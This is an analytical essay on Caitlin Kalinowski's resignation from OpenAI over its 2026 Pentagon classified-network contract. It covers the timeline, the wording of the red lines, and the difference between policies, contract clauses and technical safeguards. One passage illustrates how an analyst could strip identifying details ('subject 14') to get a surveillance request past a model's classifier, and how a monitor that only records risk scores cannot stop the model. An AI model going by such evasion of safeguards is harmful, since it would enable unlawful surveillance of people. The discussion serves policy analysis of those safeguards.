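# Kalinowski's red lines and the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon contract

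## The people, the contracts and the dates

On 7 March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division, announced that she had resigned. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War). Kalinowski named two uses of AI that she thought had received too little deliberation: surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorization, meaning machines that kill without a person's approval.

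OpenAI answered that the agreement made its own red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). A red line is a use that a company or person says must not happen, whether or not a contract forbids it.

OpenAI and Kalinowski, the engineer who left it, say they were worried about the same two things, but they word their concerns differently. A wiretap approved by a judge, for example, is domestic surveillance but would not cross Kalinowski's line. What the agreement forbids also matters, because a company can sincerely hold a red line and still sign a contract that leaves room to cross it. It is also important to know whether Kalinowski objected to the terms themselves or only to how quickly OpenAI settled and announced them. The order of events is the place to start on that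 question.

### The chronology

Three other companies had Pentagon agreements like OpenAI's: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google, and xAI (which makes Grok). Pete Hegseth runs the Pentagon. Most of the dates for the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic come from the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit Anthropic brought afterwards.

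- June 2025: The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million.
- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announced agreements with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI.
- Autumn 2025: The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and to permit "all lawful uses".
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days.
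- 9 February 2026: OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform.
- 24 February 2026: Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms.
- 26 February 2026: Anthropic's chief executive refused in public, as Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained, over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
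- 27 February 2026, 3:47 p.m.: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks.
- 28 February 2026: OpenAI published extracts from the contract, with a defence of it, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).
- 2 March 2026: OpenAI announced an amendment with new wording on the surveillance of Americans.
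- 4 March 2026: Anthropic received a letter confirming its designation as a supply-chain risk, a government label that bars or restricts a supplier.
- 7 March 2026: Kalinowski resigned.
- 27 August 2026: The court ruled that the designation was unlawful.

After the court ruling, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

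The $200 million figures at the top of the list are ceilings, according to *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which buys AI for the Pentagon. The four awards add up to $800 million only if the office takes up every option, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted that this was not guaranteed. The money was for experiments with "agentic" AI, software that carries out the steps of a task instead of only writing about them. At that stage OpenAI still pointed to its own rules, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop for *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for 'frontier AI' projects* that every use had to fit the company's usage policies, which prohibited using its tools to develop or use weapons.

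Those experiments led fairly directly to the events of February. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet sued the government to obtain. It reports that the prototypes became the basis for the tools now running on classified networks, and that the parties amended the agreements as the work grew. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon while negotiating one of these amendments. An amended OpenAI contract among the papers is dated 27 February.

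Kalinowski had been at OpenAI for about seven months when it accepted the first Pentagon agreement, and she stayed for roughly nine more. She therefore probably did not resign over military work as such, and in her resignation post she acknowledged that AI has an important role in national security.

### Kalinowski and her job title

Before joining OpenAI, Kalinowski spent nearly six years at Apple, where she was a technical lead on the MacBook Air and Mac Pro, and then more than nine years leading virtual-reality hardware at Oculus, the headset maker that Meta owns. Her last job at Meta was to lead the work on Orion, prototype augmented-reality glasses that lay digital images over what the wearer sees. Meta showed Orion in September 2024, and she joined OpenAI that November. The Next Web's *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026), the source for this career history,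 also reports that the work she built up at OpenAI included a San Francisco lab where about 100 data collectors were training a robotic arm on household tasks.

OpenAI rejects the title in that headline. In a correction issued on 9 March, which The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) reproduces, the company denied that Kalinowski had been "the head of all robotics". Her job covered the robotics division's hardware and operations, and she neither worked as a researcher nor ran the engineering side. Aditya Ramesh led the division, and Peter Welinder headed a separate one for consumer hardware.

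Many headlines still call her OpenAI's head of robotics, an understandable mistake. When she took the job in 2024, she wrote on LinkedIn that she was joining "to lead robotics and consumer hardware". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Meta Augmented Reality Vet Caitlin Kalinowski to Head Robotics Project* quoted the line at the time. OpenAI's correction does not explain whether her role had since shrunk or that description was always imprecise. Either way, her work on machines that act in the physical world gives her some standing on lethal autonomy, though neither description of her job includes negotiating with the Pentagon.

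### Classified networks and "all lawful purposes"

A classified network is a set of computers, separate from the public internet, on which a government stores and handles secret information. Only people with a security clearance may use it. A company that runs a public chatbot can look at the traffic on its own servers and close the account of someone who misuses the chatbot. When the same model runs on a classified network, the company may not know who is using it or for what. The court found that Anthropic was in this position and had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude.

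"All lawful purposes" is the contract phrase that lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law allows, unless another clause narrows it. Officials and companies have also written it as "any lawful use" and "all lawful uses", with no evident difference in meaning. Hegseth justified the phrase in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the memorandum of 9 January, by writing that the Pentagon must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Defense One (2026), the use of AI in weapons would then have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

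In practice, the "all lawful purposes" formula matters for legal conduct that a supplier wants to rule out, and there is more of this than a newcomer might expect. Amodei gave the example that, under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that powerful AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life. If the contract contains the formula with no further restrictions, a supplier has no contractual basis for objecting to this. The formula also leaves open who decides what is lawful. The Pentagon's own lawyers decide first, and a judge may never review the question.

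### A usage policy, a contract clause and a technical safeguard

A company that wants to prevent some use of its model can write a rule, negotiate a promise or build a safeguard into the software. People arguing publicly about the Pentagon deals often conflate the three.

A usage policy is a company's list of things that customers may not do. The company drafts it alone and can usually revise it alone. It binds customers only if they have agreed to follow it, which is why the Pentagon's demand in autumn 2025 so directly threatened Anthropic's policy. The version that applied to Pentagon work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described it as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

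A contract clause is a term both sides have accepted, and ordinarily neither can change it without the other's consent. If one side breaks it, the other has a remedy. OpenAI says its remedy is to terminate the agreement.

A technical safeguard is part of the system itself. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that score prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use) beside it, and keep logs for people to review. OpenAI calls its technical safeguards the safety stack and says it keeps full discretion over them under the Pentagon contract.

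The limits in a contract can differ from the limits in the software. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that, for the GenAI.mil deployment in February, OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" formula but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public gets, with its standard guardrails. ChatGPT could therefore refuse a Pentagon employee's request even if the contract allowed it. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, was closer to the reverse. Its terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but its monitoring tool could not interrupt the model. The tool only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, so any resistance from the software had to come from the model's training.

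Suppose a Pentagon analyst wants a profile of an American who organised a protest outside an army base. The Pentagon has bought the location history of the organiser's phone from a data broker. The analyst pastes in the records and asks the model where the organiser sleeps, whom they meet and which meetings they attend.

If the Pentagon has agreed to a usage policy that forbids such profiling, the analyst is breaking a rule. But the analyst may never have read the policy, and the company is unlikely to learn of a breach on a classified network. The policy may not even cover the case, since a ban on "mass" surveillance does not clearly apply to a profile of one person. The policy does not restrict the analyst if the Pentagon has refused to accept it.

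Whether a contract clause allows the request depends on its wording. If the only limit is "all lawful purposes", the request is allowed as long as the Pentagon's lawyers think that buying and using the records is legal. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March is much stricter. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals" and expressly includes the use of commercially acquired personal information. (A U.S. person is chiefly a citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever they are.) On its face, that covers the protester. A clause like this is mainly effective before anyone types a prompt, when a lawyer or supervisor tells the analyst not to try. If the analyst tries anyway, the model does not check the request against the contract. OpenAI would have to discover the breach and then decide whether to end the agreement over one profile.

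The technical safeguard is the only one of these that can act when a request is made. The model may decline, or a classifier may block the answer and flag it, even if no one present has read the contract. But the safeguard works only from the text it receives. An analyst who removes the name, leaves out the protest and asks for the daily routine of "subject 14" gives the model almost no way to distinguish an American organiser from a foreign spy. Safeguards also block legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

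OpenAI argues that several layers protect better than a usage policy alone. The example gives this some support, because the layers fail for different reasons. The analyst who disguises the request to get past the classifier also creates good evidence that the tracking was "deliberate", the word the amendment uses. That evidence helps only if someone with a clearance and a reason to object reads the log.

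## What Kalinowski said when she resigned

Kalinowski explained her resignation in a little over a hundred words. She posted most of them on X and LinkedIn on Saturday 7 March and added the rest that day in a reply to someone else's post on X.

*A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026) quoted Kalinowski's first post at length. She wrote that she cared deeply about the robotics team and that leaving "wasn't an easy call". She granted that "AI has an important role in national security". Her one-sentence complaint was that "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She also wrote that the matter was "about principle, not people", and that she had "deep respect for Sam and the team", meaning Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

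In a reply on X, Kalinowski wrote that her issue was that "the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026). She called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and added, "These are too important for deals or announcements to be rushed."

### The line on surveillance

Kalinowski accepts that AI has a place in national security, so her objection must be narrower than opposition to having the Pentagon as a customer. Her objection to surveillance depends on whether a court is involved. She did not use the word "mass", which was central to Anthropic's objection. An agency would cross her line by tracking even one American without a judge involved but, if her words are taken literally, not by watching a great many under a court order.

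From 2006 to 2015, for example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Many people who worry about mass surveillance objected to that programme. Kalinowski may object to it too, but her written red line does not cover it.

"Judicial oversight" is also vague. It could mean a warrant signed beforehand for one named person, or a periodic review of a whole programme. Kalinowski also did not say what counts as surveillance. This affects the earlier example of the analyst who pastes a protest organiser's phone locations, bought from a data broker, into the model without a judge having seen the request. If buying and analysing such records is surveillance, the analyst has crossed her line, even though the records concern only one person. If surveillance means only that the government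 itself intercepts messages or follows someone, her line doesn't cover this case. The definition matters because the government can buy this kind of data without a warrant.

### The line on force

Kalinowski drew her line at killing without human "authorization". She did not say that nobody should build or use autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator.

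If a drone finds a vehicle and an officer looks at the image and approves the strike, a person has plainly authorized that attack. Now suppose the officer sends the drone to a ten-kilometre square to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds there in the next hour. The officer has authorized the mission and set its limits, but nobody approves the particular strike. Whether this crosses Kalinowski's line depends on whether a person must authorize each attack, which she did not say. This is probably the most important case to settle, since a commander may want an autonomous weapon precisely because nobody will have the time, or a working radio link, to approve each shot.

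She also left open how much thought an authorization requires. An officer who approves forty machine-generated targets in ten minutes has formally authorized every one of them. The word "lethal" further narrows her red line, because a system that shoots down an incoming missile without human approval is autonomous but need not kill anyone.

### "More deliberation than they got"

The end of her sentence is surprisingly mild after two such stark examples. "Than they got" implies that OpenAI gave the two issues some thought. It is also odd to ask for deliberation if a use must never happen, because people deliberate about where to draw a line or how to enforce it. Someone who believed that OpenAI had agreed to help spy on Americans without a warrant would more naturally have said so.

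Her mild tone is weak evidence, though, because people who leave a company often soften what they say about it in public, and Kalinowski was careful to praise Altman and her colleagues. "Principle, not people" rules out a personal quarrel but doesn't identify the principle. It could be that no machine should kill without a person's approval, or that a company should settle its limits before it signs a contract. Michigan Public took her to be more concerned with process than with particular executives. That is fair, but she could respect the executives and still think they had signed a bad contract.

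She did not write in the post or the reply that the contract permits either of the two uses, and she cited no clause. eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*, is wrong. Writing that a line "deserved more deliberation" implies that somebody may cross it later or may have drawn it in the wrong place, but she accused nobody of having crossed it already. Her job was in robotics hardware and operations, and it is not clear that she had read more of the contract than the extracts OpenAI published on 28 February. Her resignation is therefore poor evidence about what the contract allows.

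### What "without the guardrails defined" could mean

She began her reply with "To be clear", presumably because she thought people had misunderstood the first post or were about to. The reply was mostly about speed. The Next Web (2026) found it "more precise about the nature of the complaint", and TechRadar concluded that the pace of the decision had troubled her, not the idea of a defence partnership.

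Her first sentence is about the announcement, but her last is about "deals or announcements", which extends the charge of haste to the decision itself. If only the announcement had been hasty, OpenAI might have negotiated a careful contract and then explained it badly, which is a public relations fault.

"Guardrails" is less clear. People use the word for usage policies, contract clauses and technical safeguards, and she did not say which she meant. She is unlikely to have meant that OpenAI had nothing in writing, since its amended agreement is dated the same day as the announcement.

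She may have meant that the wording was too vague to count as a definition, which would be a complaint about the contract, even if she blamed haste for it. Or she may have meant that OpenAI's staff and the public could not see the limits when Altman announced the deal. That would be a complaint about the announcement, and it would be just as valid if the clauses were excellent. Since she was an engineer, she may also have been thinking of OpenAI's safety stack. A company can promise technical safeguards in a contract well before anyone has worked out how they will run on a classified network.

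"Governance" also has two meanings. Inside a company it usually refers to who makes a decision and who can check it. In AI policy it can also mean the rules about what a system may do, and in that sense an undefined guardrail is a failure of governance. "First and foremost" makes governance her main concern but not necessarily her only one, so she did not deny objecting to the terms. But when she was trying to be clear and could have said that the terms were bad, she said instead that OpenAI had rushed.

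### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI confirmed the resignation and told reporters that it had no plans to replace her, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026). The company argued that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" while making clear its red lines of "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". It acknowledged that people have "strong views" and promised to keep talking to employees, government, civil society and communities around the world.

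Taken literally, those seven words are stricter than anything Kalinowski asked for. They rule out domestic surveillance even with a warrant, and autonomous weapons even where a human has authorized their use. They also cover different people, because "domestic" refers to place and "Americans" to nationality. Only Kalinowski's line covers an American living in Berlin, and only OpenAI's covers a German student in Ohio. OpenAI probably did not intend the phrase to be this exact, since a spokesperson was summarizing a contract whose clauses are longer and more qualified.

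OpenAI did not mention human control over force in this statement. Michigan Public and Engadget quote the same sentence, which contains no such phrase. The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*, which carries a Reuters report, paraphrases the red lines as excluding "domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons" and also does not mention a human role.

On 27 February, Altman had spoken instead of "human responsibility for the use of force". The two statements forbid different things, because authorization has to come before an attack, while responsibility can mean answering for it afterwards. The officer who sent the drone to the ten-kilometre square is responsible for whatever it destroys there, without having approved any individual strike. That mission is compatible with Altman's phrase and may also be compatible with Kalinowski's line, but "no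 autonomous weapons" would forbid it.

OpenAI also answered only half of the complaint in its reply. It restated the red lines, which might reassure someone who feared that the contract allowed surveillance or killer robots. It did not address the concern that the company had decided too quickly, although Altman had already admitted to some haste.

### Terms, process or both

Kalinowski may have objected to the terms of the agreement because she thought they would let the Pentagon cross the two lines, or would do too little to stop it. This would explain why she described the two uses so exactly, since someone annoyed only about speed had no need to mention judges. The amendment of 2 March is evidence against this reading, because OpenAI had announced tighter wording on surveillance five days before she said she was leaving, but it doesn't rule the reading out. The new wording was about surveillance,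 so she could still have been worried about weapons. She may also have thought the new wording inadequate, or have decided to leave before OpenAI announced it and waited to tell the public.

If she objected to the process, the plainest reading of the reply is right: OpenAI should not have settled such serious questions in a hurry, whatever answers it reached. The amendment fits this reading, because a company that rewrites an agreement three days after announcing it gives critics good reason to think it wasn't ready. Her strong reaction is harder to explain. Companies rush announcements all the time, and few people give up a senior job over the timing of a contract they think is sound. Kalinowski said these matters are "too important" to rush. But they are important because of what a badly written contract might permit, so her objection to the process is also partly about the terms.

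So the two complaints may be one. If OpenAI signed before it had defined its guardrails, then the flawed process made the contract defective. This reading takes both the post and the reply at face value, which is a point in its favour, but it is hard to refute because almost any contract written quickly will leave something undefined. Testing it would require knowing why the gaps exist. OpenAI may have left a term vague because it ran out of time, or the Pentagon may have wanted it vague, in which case another month of deliberation might have produced the same words.

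These readings differ most clearly on what she would have done if events had gone another way, and on what the records of the deal should contain.

| Her objection | If OpenAI had signed the same contract after a careful review | If OpenAI had rushed but secured tight limits | What the records should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | She would still have objected. | She would have had no reason to leave. | Clauses that permit the two uses or fail to prevent them |
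| Process | She would have had no reason to leave. | She would still have objected. | A short negotiation and little consultation, however good the clauses |
| Both | A careful review would have changed the contract. | She would have had a much smaller complaint. | Vague or missing definitions at signing, and later attempts to supply them |

### Her later statements and jobs

Reuters could not reach Kalinowski on the day she resigned, and she does not appear to have published a fuller explanation since. Michigan Public quoted her as saying that she was taking a little time off but remained "very focused on building responsible physical AI". This suggests that she had not lost faith in the field, but it does not help in choosing between the readings.

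She also sits on the board of Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police. She joined the board in August 2019, when she ran virtual-reality hardware at Facebook (Rivers, 2019, *Axon Adds Facebook Exec Caitlin Kalinowski to Board*). In a statement that Critical Comms published, she said she hoped to "improve officer training and the outcomes of encounters between law enforcement and communities". Axon's *Schedule 14A* (2026), a notice to shareholders, lists her among nine nominees for election at its 28 May 2026 annual meeting, so the company still wanted her as a director after she left OpenAI.

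Kalinowski's line concerns surveillance without court oversight, and she has never claimed to oppose all surveillance, so her position is compatible with being a director of a company that sells cameras to the police. The board seat also fits her remark about national security, in that she seems comfortable with technology for public bodies that use force. It is very weak evidence of why she left OpenAI, because she took the seat five years before she started there.

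A second-hand report that she has since joined Anthropic would be more suggestive, if true. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, dates the move to August 2026 and credits The Information and Fortune. Neither Kalinowski nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed it, and VectorShift's undated biography, *Caitlin Kalinowski*, lists no employer after OpenAI.

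Even a confirmed move to Anthropic would prove little about why she resigned in March. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, so it would be a natural choice for someone who disliked the terms OpenAI accepted, but equally for someone who thought OpenAI had been hasty or who liked the job. The move would not be unusual either. 钟 cites a February 2026 report by the firm SignalFire, which found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to join OpenAI.

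## How OpenAI negotiated and announced the deal

Reporters have reconstructed the last week of February almost hour by hour, so outsiders can check Kalinowski's charge that the deal was rushed. *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times account by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes based on interviews with a dozen people, dates the opening call to Wednesday 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. Altman announced the agreement on Friday night, less than three days later. He negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, who was still negotiating with Anthropic.

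Accounts differ on who approached whom. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (New York Times, 2026) credits Altman with starting the talks. But Michael told the New Yorker that he "needed to hurry and find alternatives" and called Altman, who "was willing to jump". If Michael is right, the urgency came from the Pentagon, which was about to lose its only supplier of AI for classified work.

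OpenAI and the Pentagon had dealt with each other before this agreement. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) cited sources who thought that talks about classified use had "accelerated" during the quarrel with Anthropic, so there must have been some earlier contact, though nobody has published a date for it. OpenAI also had an existing contract to amend, and it had accepted the "all lawful uses" formula for GenAI.mil a few weeks before. Albergotti reported that the GenAI.mil decision took months because OpenAI was unsure whether its employees would accept the deployment. Some of them wanted it, partly so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage.

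OpenAI had therefore been thinking about the military as a customer for longer than three days. But GenAI.mil was an unclassified service, and OpenAI spent far less time on the agreement for classified networks, where the military does its most sensitive work. The questions Kalinowski raised are much harder on those networks.

### From the first call to the announcement

Most of the times below, all for Washington, come from Frenkel and colleagues.

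- Wednesday 25 February: Altman and Michael spoke by phone. Within a day they had a rough framework, in which OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and kept the right to put its own technical guardrails on its models.
- Thursday 26 February, evening: Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was going to "see if there is a deal". The talks could still have collapsed, according to Newser's *OpenAI Chief Jumps Into Pentagon-Anthropic AI Fray*, a digest of a Wall Street Journal report.
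- Friday 27 February, morning: Altman spoke about the dispute on CNBC and admitted, "I'm not sure where this is going to go", as quoted in OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).
- Friday, soon after Trump's 3:47 p.m. order against Anthropic: Altman told a meeting of all OpenAI's staff that an agreement was emerging.
- Friday, 5:14 p.m.: Hegseth announced that he had designated Anthropic a security risk.
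- Friday, about 10 p.m.: Altman was on the phone to Michael, finalising the details.
- Friday, 10:12 p.m.: Bloomberg reported that Altman had announced the deal.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that OpenAI signed the classified-network version of its contract on 27 February. Nobody has published the time of signing, so the two sides may have signed before the 10 p.m. call, after it, or even after Altman's post. They had no agreement on Thursday evening and a signed one by the end of Friday.

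The software safeguards were less settled. Altman wrote in his post that OpenAI "will build technical safeguards", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). The future tense gives some support to Kalinowski's phrase "without the guardrails defined" if she meant the safety stack. It supports the phrase less if she meant the contract, because the clauses OpenAI published the next day did set limits, whether or not they were well drafted.

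### Deliberation inside OpenAI

In his Thursday memo, Altman told staff there had been meetings about the Pentagon "over the past couple of days". He promised more meetings with the safety teams on Friday "before we decide what to do", then an all-hands meeting and office hours as soon as possible. By then he and Michael had their framework, or very nearly had it.

*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes the Friday afternoon all-hands, drawing on an attendee's account and a written summary. Altman told employees that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force the company to override a model that refused a task. He also said the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work for government customers,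 also spoke. One of them blamed Anthropic's break with the Pentagon partly on Amodei, whose blog posts had upset officials.

Goldman's article is timestamped 5:43 p.m., so the meeting probably took place in the two hours after Trump's order. Employees then had between four and a half and six and a half hours to object before Altman announced the deal. They could have made themselves heard in that time but could hardly have studied a contract, and there is no sign that ordinary employees saw the text.

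OpenAI's leaders told the meeting that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for them. They worried that AI-driven spying could threaten democracy, but accepted that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without surveillance abroad. This is surprising, because the gap that critics found over the following weekend concerned Americans, whose personal data the government can buy. On the afternoon of the meeting, Michael was pressing Anthropic to allow analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. OpenAI may not have known this. But if its leaders had worried mostly about surveillance of foreigners, Kalinowski was probably right that surveillance of Americans had received too little thought.

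OpenAI's employees disagreed openly about the deal. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Leo Gao, who works on keeping AI models aligned with human intentions, accused the company of agreeing to "all lawful purposes" and adding "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Boaz Barak, who also works on alignment and safety, defended the agreement. He thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because a technology company will always depend somewhat on how the Pentagon interprets the terms.

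In an open letter, OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's stand and urged their own executives to resist the Pentagon's pressure. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reports that nearly 100 employees signed it and places the letter hours after Altman's announcement of the deal. But Axios had already reported on the letter before the announcement, and dated the signing to Thursday. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of discontent with the deal than Hvylya's dating suggests. Some signatories may have been content with the terms OpenAI then obtained, which its executives presented as protecting the same red lines.

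After the announcement, some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and share their analysis with concerned employees, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Granting this modest request would have answered many of the doubts without publishing anything. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it agreed.

Much less is known about the role of the people with formal power to stop or delay the deal. OpenAI has not said whether its board approved the agreement or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices, reviewed it. The company's long defence of the deal mentions neither. One director, Paul Nakasone, used to run the National Security Agency and U.S. Cyber Command, so the board had relevant expertise, but nobody has reported that he took part.

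Altman promised to meet the safety teams on Friday, but who attended and what they advised has not become public either. No one has reported whether Kalinowski or the robotics division had a say. OpenAI may have carried out a careful review in private. If it did, it had good reason to mention it that week, when critics were accusing it of carelessness, so its silence is weak evidence that no such review took place.

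### OpenAI's reasons for hurrying

On the night of Saturday 28 February, Altman conceded in a public question session on X that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said OpenAI had moved quickly to try to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies, which he thought could damage the whole industry. He predicted that OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if this worked, and that otherwise people would go on calling the company "rushed and uncareful".

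Altman's lobbying is evidence that he meant it. He urged the Pentagon not to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he criticised the label publicly after Hegseth had announced it. According to Briefly's *Scoop*, a summary of an Axios report, he also told staff it was odd to be trying to "save" Anthropic when, in his view, Amodei had long been trying to destroy OpenAI. Those messages are weaker evidence, because someone taking a competitor's business would have reason to describe himself this way to uneasy employees.

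A quick deal could also make the dispute worse. Frenkel and colleagues call the OpenAI framework Michael's "ace up his sleeve". When the Friday deadline passed, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over only a few words, but Michael already had another supplier and could stop negotiating. Altman may have sincerely wanted to rescue Anthropic and still made it easier for the Pentagon to drop the company.

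De-escalation also explains the talks on Wednesday and Thursday better than it explains the announcement on Friday night. By then, OpenAI could no longer prevent Hegseth's action against Anthropic, which he had taken at 5:14 p.m. Goldman reported that Trump had allowed six months to phase out Anthropic's models, so waiting until Monday would probably have made little practical difference to the Pentagon. OpenAI might answer that the Pentagon could have withdrawn its offer over the weekend, but nobody has reported such a threat.

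The results were poor by Altman's own test. On 4 March, Anthropic received the letter confirming its designation. Michael emailed Anthropic the same day to say "we are very close here", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but the two sides had already been close before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's second reason was that it wanted every lab to have access to the same terms, so it asked the Pentagon to offer them to all AI companies and to try to resolve matters with Anthropic. This would be a good reason to settle quickly if the other companies were waiting for a model to follow, but xAI had already agreed to "all lawful purposes". Google later reached a classified agreement too. The government had not released either company's contract when The Intercept published its findings in September, so it is impossible to tell whether either got OpenAI's terms.

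OpenAI also argued that it had been cautious, writing that it "originally did not jump into a contract for classified deployment" because its safeguards and systems were not ready, and that it had been working hard on them since. Anthropic did go onto classified networks first, but caution may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's delay. OpenAI lacked the security accreditation for the classified systems that Anthropic's models ran on, according to Hvylya's account of a New Yorker investigation, and it did not announce a deal to put its technology into Amazon Web Services, which the Pentagon relies on heavily, until the morning of 27 February. That night, Altman was still promising to build some of the safeguards. OpenAI has not published the date on which it judged its safeguards ready or named who made that judgement.

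Money is a less obvious motive than the $200 million ceiling suggests because, according to Poulson, the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under OpenAI's 2025 agreement. Replacing Anthropic as the military's main supplier could be worth far more in the long run, but the immediate payment does not explain a rush on a Friday night.

### The amendment of 2 March

On Saturday, OpenAI published extracts from the contract, and readers quickly noticed that the surveillance clause covered only "private information", which did not clearly include data the government buys. During the question session, Mulligan acknowledged, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", though she maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

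Mulligan gave a weaker answer when someone on X asked whether the Pentagon could obtain or analyse such data at scale, replying that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. Mulligan is a former Pentagon official and was one of the deal's main public defenders, so her mistake suggests that OpenAI had not worked out its position on the subject before it signed, although a hurried reply on social media is not legal advice.

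According to Palazzolo's *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action*, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app surged over the weekend, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. Critics covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with chalk.

Altman went back to Michael and asked to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop*. By Monday night they had agreed on wording that explicitly covered commercially acquired data. Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

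The parties had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it. OpenAI did not mention this in its notice that day and wrote that the two sides had "worked together to add additional language to our agreement". Nobody appears to have reported when they signed.

Altman made his better-known admission the same day, in a post to employees that he later shared on X. He wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and explained that he had been trying to avoid "a much worse outcome", but "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) has a timestamp equivalent to 9:58 p.m. on Monday in Washington, so the post was public no later than that evening.

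On Saturday he had conceded that the deal itself was rushed, but on Monday he apologised mainly for how OpenAI had presented it, even as he was changing its terms. "Get this out" most naturally refers to the announcement, "looked" concerns appearances, and he also wrote that such complicated issues "demand clear communication".

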